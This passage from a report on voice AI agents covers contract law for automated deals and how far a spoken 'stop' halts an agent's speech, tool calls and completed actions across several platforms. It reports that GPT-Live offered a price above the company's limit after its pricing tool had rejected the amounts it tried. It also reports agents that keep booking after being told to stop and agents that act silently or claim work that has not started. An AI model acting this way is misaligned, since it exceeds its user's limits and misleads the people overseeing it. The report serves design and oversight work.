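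The duties don't apply to contracts that people make entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications". This exception probably doesn't cover a voice agent, because it makes most sense when a person reads and answers each message, and a voice agent handles every caller with the same program. But this reading is untested, and a spoken conversation is individual in the sense that each reply responds to one customer.

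The Directive covers "information society services", and EU rules generally exclude voice telephony services from that category. Article 11 would therefore probably apply to a voice agent in an airline's app, but might not apply to the same agent on the airline's telephone line. One could argue that an automated agent differs from the telephone services lawmakers had in mind, but that reading is also untested.

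The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 allows member states to require sellers to confirm offers made by telephone, with the consumer bound only after signing the offer or sending written consent. In countries that adopt this rule, a "yeah" on the telephone cannot complete the sale, however the agent interprets it. The directive also usually lets consumers withdraw from a distance contract within 14 days, but this right does not cover airline tickets, so it would not help the caller in the flight example.

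### UNCITRAL's Model Law

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, published a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* that countries may choose to adopt. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent that attribution.

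Under an exception in Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This would rarely help someone whose assistant booked a flight to the wrong city, because the airline would see nothing unusual about a ticket to New York.

The exception would be just as hard for the freight company to use. In one call, GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos after the pricing tool had rejected the amounts it tried. The company's limit was 21,000, but the trucker could not have known this. If Article 8 applied and the trucker accepted, the company would probably have to honour the offer. This reading is untested, and a court might also ask whether 24,000 pesos was plainly too high for the route.

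The Model Law has no counterpart to section 10, so it gives a caller no special right to cancel after a cut-off. But under Article 10, a company generally can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule just because it used an automated system. If national law requires sellers to let customers correct their orders, an airline can't defend itself by saying that its voice agent cut the caller off.

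## Stopping an agent by voice

A user who hears an agent booking the wrong flight will probably say "wait, stop". The agent may go quiet at once and still buy the ticket. Interruptibility is the degree to which a user can halt an agent's speech, its pending work and its actions while they are under way, and an agent can be good at one of these and bad at the others. (Orseau and Armstrong used the word differently in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which asks whether a learning agent that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid interruption.)

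### Five layers

A spoken "stop" can take effect at five layers.

| Layer | What stopping means | In the flight example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | Silence speech the agent has already generated | "I'm booking your flight to New..." breaks off |
| Generation | Stop the model writing any more | The model adds no further words or tool calls |
| Queued calls | Withdraw calls that haven't started | The booking never reaches the airline |
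| Running calls | Cancel calls under way | The airline drops a half-finished booking |
| Finished actions | Reverse what has happened | The airline refunds the ticket |

Different software often controls each layer. The user's phone plays the audio, a model company's server generates the reply, the developer's application runs the tools, and the airline holds the booking. A command that stops one layer may not reach the others.

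Stopping speech and cancelling an action are separate decisions. Xu and colleagues find that interruption benchmarks show more clearly whether a system stopped or resumed talking than whether it correctly changed the operation. Telephone users also have trouble telling whether the operation changed, because they can directly observe only the audio.

### What an interruption does to a tool call

A barge-in may do little beyond stopping the audio. In its developer documentation, OpenAI warns that for tasks GPT-Live has delegated, "Interrupting the spoken conversation leaves backend work running." The developer's application has to either let that work finish or cancel it. If the application tells GPT-Live to stop speaking about a request, that doesn't cancel the work either.

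Muting the microphone also leaves the work running. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, closing the session cancels background responses that are still queued, but one that is already active can finish. Tasks that the developer runs on a separate system continue until that system stops them. Hanging up may therefore not stop a ticket purchase.

When Google's Gemini Live detects an interruption, the server cancels the reply, but it also discards any pending tool calls and sends their IDs to the application, according to Google's *Gemini Live API reference*. The application may already have started those calls. Google's *Live API*, a reference for the same kind of connection, describes the message as a notice that the calls should not have run. If they had side effects, the application "may attempt to undo" them.

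Google sends this message only when the user interrupts the model's output. Google's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes tools that run in the background by default while the conversation continues. Suppose the model says "I'm booking your ticket now" and the user says "stop" two seconds after it finishes speaking. There is no output left to interrupt, so the application would presumably get no automatic cancellation. The model would have to understand "stop" as a new request, and the developer would need to have given it a way to cancel.

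An agent can also stop when the user wants it to continue. By default, the start of any speech interrupts Gemini's reply, so an "mm-hm" at the wrong moment could withdraw a booking the user wants.

LiveKit's *Function tools* explains that when a tool is interrupted, the framework removes the call from the conversation history and ignores its result, but the tool's code keeps running until it returns. This is harmless for a weather lookup, but if the tool was booking a flight, the airline may issue a ticket that the language model has no record of requesting. If the user then asks whether the booking went through, the model could wrongly answer no, or book again.

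LiveKit advises developers to disable interruptions for any tool that writes data. This prevents half-completed orders, but it also means the user can't interrupt the task by speaking. ElevenLabs' *Tool interruptions* describes a similar setting, which a developer can apply while a tool runs or for the agent's whole turn. A better design would keep listening during a payment, let the payment finish safely, and treat "stop" as a request to reverse it.

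For slow tasks, LiveKit offers tools that run in the background. LiveKit's *Async tools* explains that these run to completion by default, whatever the user does, because most orders and payments aren't safe to stop partway through. Developers can mark a tool as cancellable, but a barge-in alone still doesn't cancel it. The language model has to recognise that the user wants the task stopped and call a separate cancellation tool.

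Pipecat, a competing framework, has the opposite default. According to its documentation, an interruption cancels a tool call unless the developer turns that setting off.

| Interface | What an interruption does to a tool call by default |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-Live | Background work continues |
| Gemini Live | The server discards pending calls and notifies the application |
| LiveKit, ordinary tool | The tool continues and the software ignores its result |
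| LiveKit, background tool | The tool continues |
| Pipecat | The software cancels the call |

Two agents that sound identical could therefore do opposite things when a user speaks over them. Pipecat's default gives more weight to the user's "stop", but the Pipecat agent in the freight negotiation study also stopped at nearly every backchannel. An agent that cancels on every interruption needs a detector that can reliably tell interruptions from backchannels.

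Queued tool calls need their own protection. Deepgram's voice agents begin preparing a reply before the software confirms that the user's turn has ended. They always held the audio until then but sent tool calls immediately, so an agent could end a phone call or book an appointment before the user had finished speaking. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user's turn is confirmed* describes an option that holds calls to a chosen tool and discards them if the user keeps speaking. It is off by default, so a developer has to turn it on for each risky tool.

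### Who has to undo the action

In all of these interfaces, the developer's application is responsible for undoing side effects. The model company can't refund an airline ticket, and it may not know whether the airline issued one. If the developer hasn't built a way to reverse a booking, the user has to notice the mistake and contact the airline.

OpenAI recommends that the application keep a separate ID for each action and a revision number for each changed request. If a user changes an appointment request from Friday to Thursday, the application can recognise a late result for Friday and ignore it. But ignoring the result won't cancel a Friday appointment that the clinic has already made, so the application also has to check whether the clinic booked it. OpenAI says the application should confirm that a cancellation succeeded before the agent announces it.

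### "Wait, stop" at different moments

The same command to stop can prevent an action, arrive halfway through it or come too late. LiveKit's *Async Tools for Voice Agents* describes a simulated refund that takes about 14 seconds. The agent spends six seconds checking the order and eight moving the money. It can safely cancel during the check, but not once the money starts to move.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and then decides to keep the item. For the table, also suppose that the agent holds the refund for a few seconds before sending it, and that the cancellation arrives two seconds after the customer starts to say "wait, stop".

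| Customer starts speaking | Cancellation arrives | State of the refund | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s before dispatch | 1 s before dispatch | Queued | Withdraw it |
| 3 s after dispatch | 5 s after dispatch | Checking the order | Cancel it |
| 5 s after dispatch | 7 s after dispatch | Moving the money | Let it finish, then offer to reverse it |
| 15 s after dispatch | 17 s after dispatch | Finished | Offer to reverse it |

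In the third row, the customer started speaking while the agent was still checking the order, but the cancellation arrived a second after the money began to move. The safe period lasts six seconds, but with a two-second delay, the customer has to start speaking within four seconds of dispatch.

LiveKit's sample code marks the whole refund as cancellable, so a cancellation could arrive while the money is moving. LiveKit notes that a developer can block cancellation during that phase. Without the block, the application might abandon its own task after the payment company has accepted the request. The agent would then say it had cancelled the refund, even though the customer would still receive the money.

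In the last two rows, the agent should offer a reversal because reversing a refund means charging the customer again. Saying "stop" authorizes the agent to halt a payment but is weak evidence of permission to make a new one.

### How long the cancellation window must be

The delay depends on whether the software cancels when it detects any voice or waits until it has recognized the words. Waiting is slower, but it prevents a cough from canceling a booking. These times are illustrative, based on a fast speech detector and a half-second endpoint wait.

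| Step | Cancel on any speech | Cancel on the words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a voice | 0.2 s | Happens during the next step |
| Hear "wait, stop" | Not needed | 0.8 s |
| Wait for the end of the turn | Not needed | 0.5 s |
| Recognise the words | Not needed | 0.2 s |
| Language model requests cancellation | Not needed | 0.3 s |
| Send the request over the network | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Tool stops | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
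| Total | 0.4 s | 2.0 s |

A real system could take longer. LiveKit gives the language model one tool to list the running tasks and another to cancel a task by its ID. If the model has to use both, it runs twice, which would add another 0.3 seconds here.

Settings that prevent false alarms can also add delay. Google lets developers choose how much speech Gemini Live must detect before it registers that someone has started talking. A longer requirement filters out brief noises, but a half-second requirement might miss a quick "stop" entirely.

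The user also needs time to react. Let *r* be the time between hearing what the agent is about to do and starting to object, and let *d* be the delay before the cancellation takes effect. If *W* is the time between the announcement and the moment when the action becomes irreversible, the command works only if:

*W* ≥ *r* + *d*

If the user takes one second to react, the shortest window is 1.4 seconds when any speech cancels the action and 3.0 seconds when the agent has to understand the words. The window has to start when the user hears "New York", which may be well after the model generates it.

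Those windows would still be too short for many people. If the times above are medians, roughly half of all commands would come too late for a window of exactly that length. Developers should plan for slower cases. Suppose 95 percent of users start to object within two seconds, and 95 percent of cancellations take effect within three seconds of that. At most 5 percent would exceed each limit, so a five-second window would catch at least 90 percent of commands. Someone who stutters and blocks on the "s" of "stop" may need longer, and would be better served by a button.

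A cancellation window is a second safeguard for users who say "yes" and immediately notice a mistake. It can't replace a read-back and a "yes" before an expensive booking, because it treats silence as consent.

### When "stop" means "stop talking"

Suppose an agent is booking a flight in the background while it reads out the baggage rules, and the user says "OK, stop". They may want to cancel the booking, or they may just have heard enough about baggage. GPT-Live leaves the work running by default, which would be wrong if the user wanted to cancel. Pipecat's default would be right in that case, but wrong if they only wanted the agent to stop talking.

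When a user says "stop," the agent can mostly avoid guessing whether they mean only its speech or also the task. It should stop talking immediately, since the user wants that either way, and hold any state-changing call it hasn't yet sent. Then it can ask, "Should I stop the booking too?" If the user says no, the booking is delayed by only a few seconds.

A running call is harder, because the action may finish before the user answers. Let *H* be the harm from completing an unwanted action, *L* the loss from cancelling a wanted one, and *q* the probability that the user meant the action. The agent should cancel if:

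*q* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If an unwanted ticket costs 640 dollars and booking again is 20 dollars' worth of trouble, the threshold is about 3 percent (20 divided by 660), so the agent should cancel at almost any sign that the user meant to stop the booking. If the fare is about to rise by 300 dollars, a mistaken cancellation would cost 320 dollars, and the threshold would be about 33 percent (320 divided by 960).

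### When a bystander says "stop"

Someone other than the user may say "stop" while an agent is working, such as a child in the back seat, a passer-by or an actor on television. Xu and colleagues warn that a recognised voice is not proof of authority. They are mainly concerned with agents that carry out a request for the wrong person, but the same problem arises when the wrong person tries to stop an agent.

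More people should usually be allowed to stop an action than to start it. A pause is easy to reverse, and a bystander may have noticed something the user missed, such as the wrong name on a booking. An agent that responded only to the user's voice would ignore that warning. One sensible rule would let anyone pause a state-changing action but let only the user cancel it permanently or reverse it. The agent would resume if the user said "carry on".

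If an agent stops for any voice, a prankster could keep interrupting someone's shopping, which is tolerable. The same rule would be dangerous when the agent is calling for help. An attacker could shout "stop" after the victim has asked their phone to call the police. Pausing isn't the safer choice there, so the agent shouldn't stop for just anyone.

### When the user hears nothing

Users can't stop an action they don't know about. In Full-Duplex-Bench v3, Gemini Live 3.1 sometimes called tools without ever speaking. Developers can also make an agent quiet on purpose. GPT-Live lets them suppress its automatic acknowledgements while a tool runs. Google offers a "silent" policy that adds a tool's result to the model's context without prompting a reply. It also describes a "fire-and-forget" pattern in which the application never returns a result to the model, so the model might be unable to tell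 a user who asks what happened.

Silence is reasonable for a lookup that the user would find tedious to hear about. For a purchase, silence makes *r* in the formula unlimited, so no cancellation window would be long enough. Automatic cancellation of the kind RASSG uses doesn't require the user to notice anything, but it relies on signs that the user's instruction is wrong or about to change, and a user who has finished speaking and is waiting for a reply may not give any.

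Spoken updates are not fully reliable either. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live saying "I'm checking that" does not confirm that background work has started. An agent can therefore work silently or sound as if it is working when it isn't. The application should generate the notice from the task's actual state and send it before a state-changing call becomes irreversible.

On a device with a screen, the application can list the running tasks, each with its own stop button. OpenAI recommends tracking speech and background work separately so that an interface can show both. A telephone caller needs a spoken equivalent, such as "I'm about to pay for the New York ticket".

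### Robots that commit to a little at a time

Physical movement is hard to take back, since a robot can't undo a collision. Xu and colleagues describe MIRA, a system that lets an Astribot S1 robot speak, listen and gesture at the same time. One part of its controller handles interruptions quickly, while another makes slower decisions about turn-taking. MIRA plans movements ahead but sends only a short, cancellable stretch of motion to the robot's body at a time, so the software can still change the rest.

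The length of that stretch affects how far a robot can move after someone tells it to stop. Suppose a robot's hand moves at half a metre per second, and the robot takes 0.4 seconds to react to "stop". If it had released two seconds of motion that it couldn't cancel, the hand could travel up to 1.2 metres after the command began. If it had released only 0.2 seconds, the limit would be 0.3 metres. MIRA can also cancel the part it has released, which should reduce the distance further, though a real arm needs some time to brake.

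The tests of MIRA covered live speech and interruptions on a real robot. According to Xu and colleagues, the tests did not establish the whole sequence of permission to act, checking the result and correcting a mistake.

Software agents can copy part of this approach by splitting a task into steps and carrying them out one at a time. A booking could become a search, a temporary hold on a seat and a payment, with a chance to stop before each. But the payment can't be split into brief, harmless parts, so the agent needs the clearest permission just before that step.

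### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state.

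These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

An ordinary flight-booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even when a system is high-risk, Article 14 gives the power to stop it to the people responsible for overseeing it, who may work for the company that uses it. Article 14 would not give a caller to an automated emergency line a personal right to halt the system by saying "stop".

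A voice command might qualify as a "similar procedure", but a provider would be unwise to rely on one alone because detectors still miss some interruptions. The command would have to stop the agent's tool calls as well as its speech for the system to come to a halt. The safe state depends on the task. A surgical robot shouldn't let go of a blood vessel it is clamping, and a payment system may need to finish a transfer it has begun before it stops.
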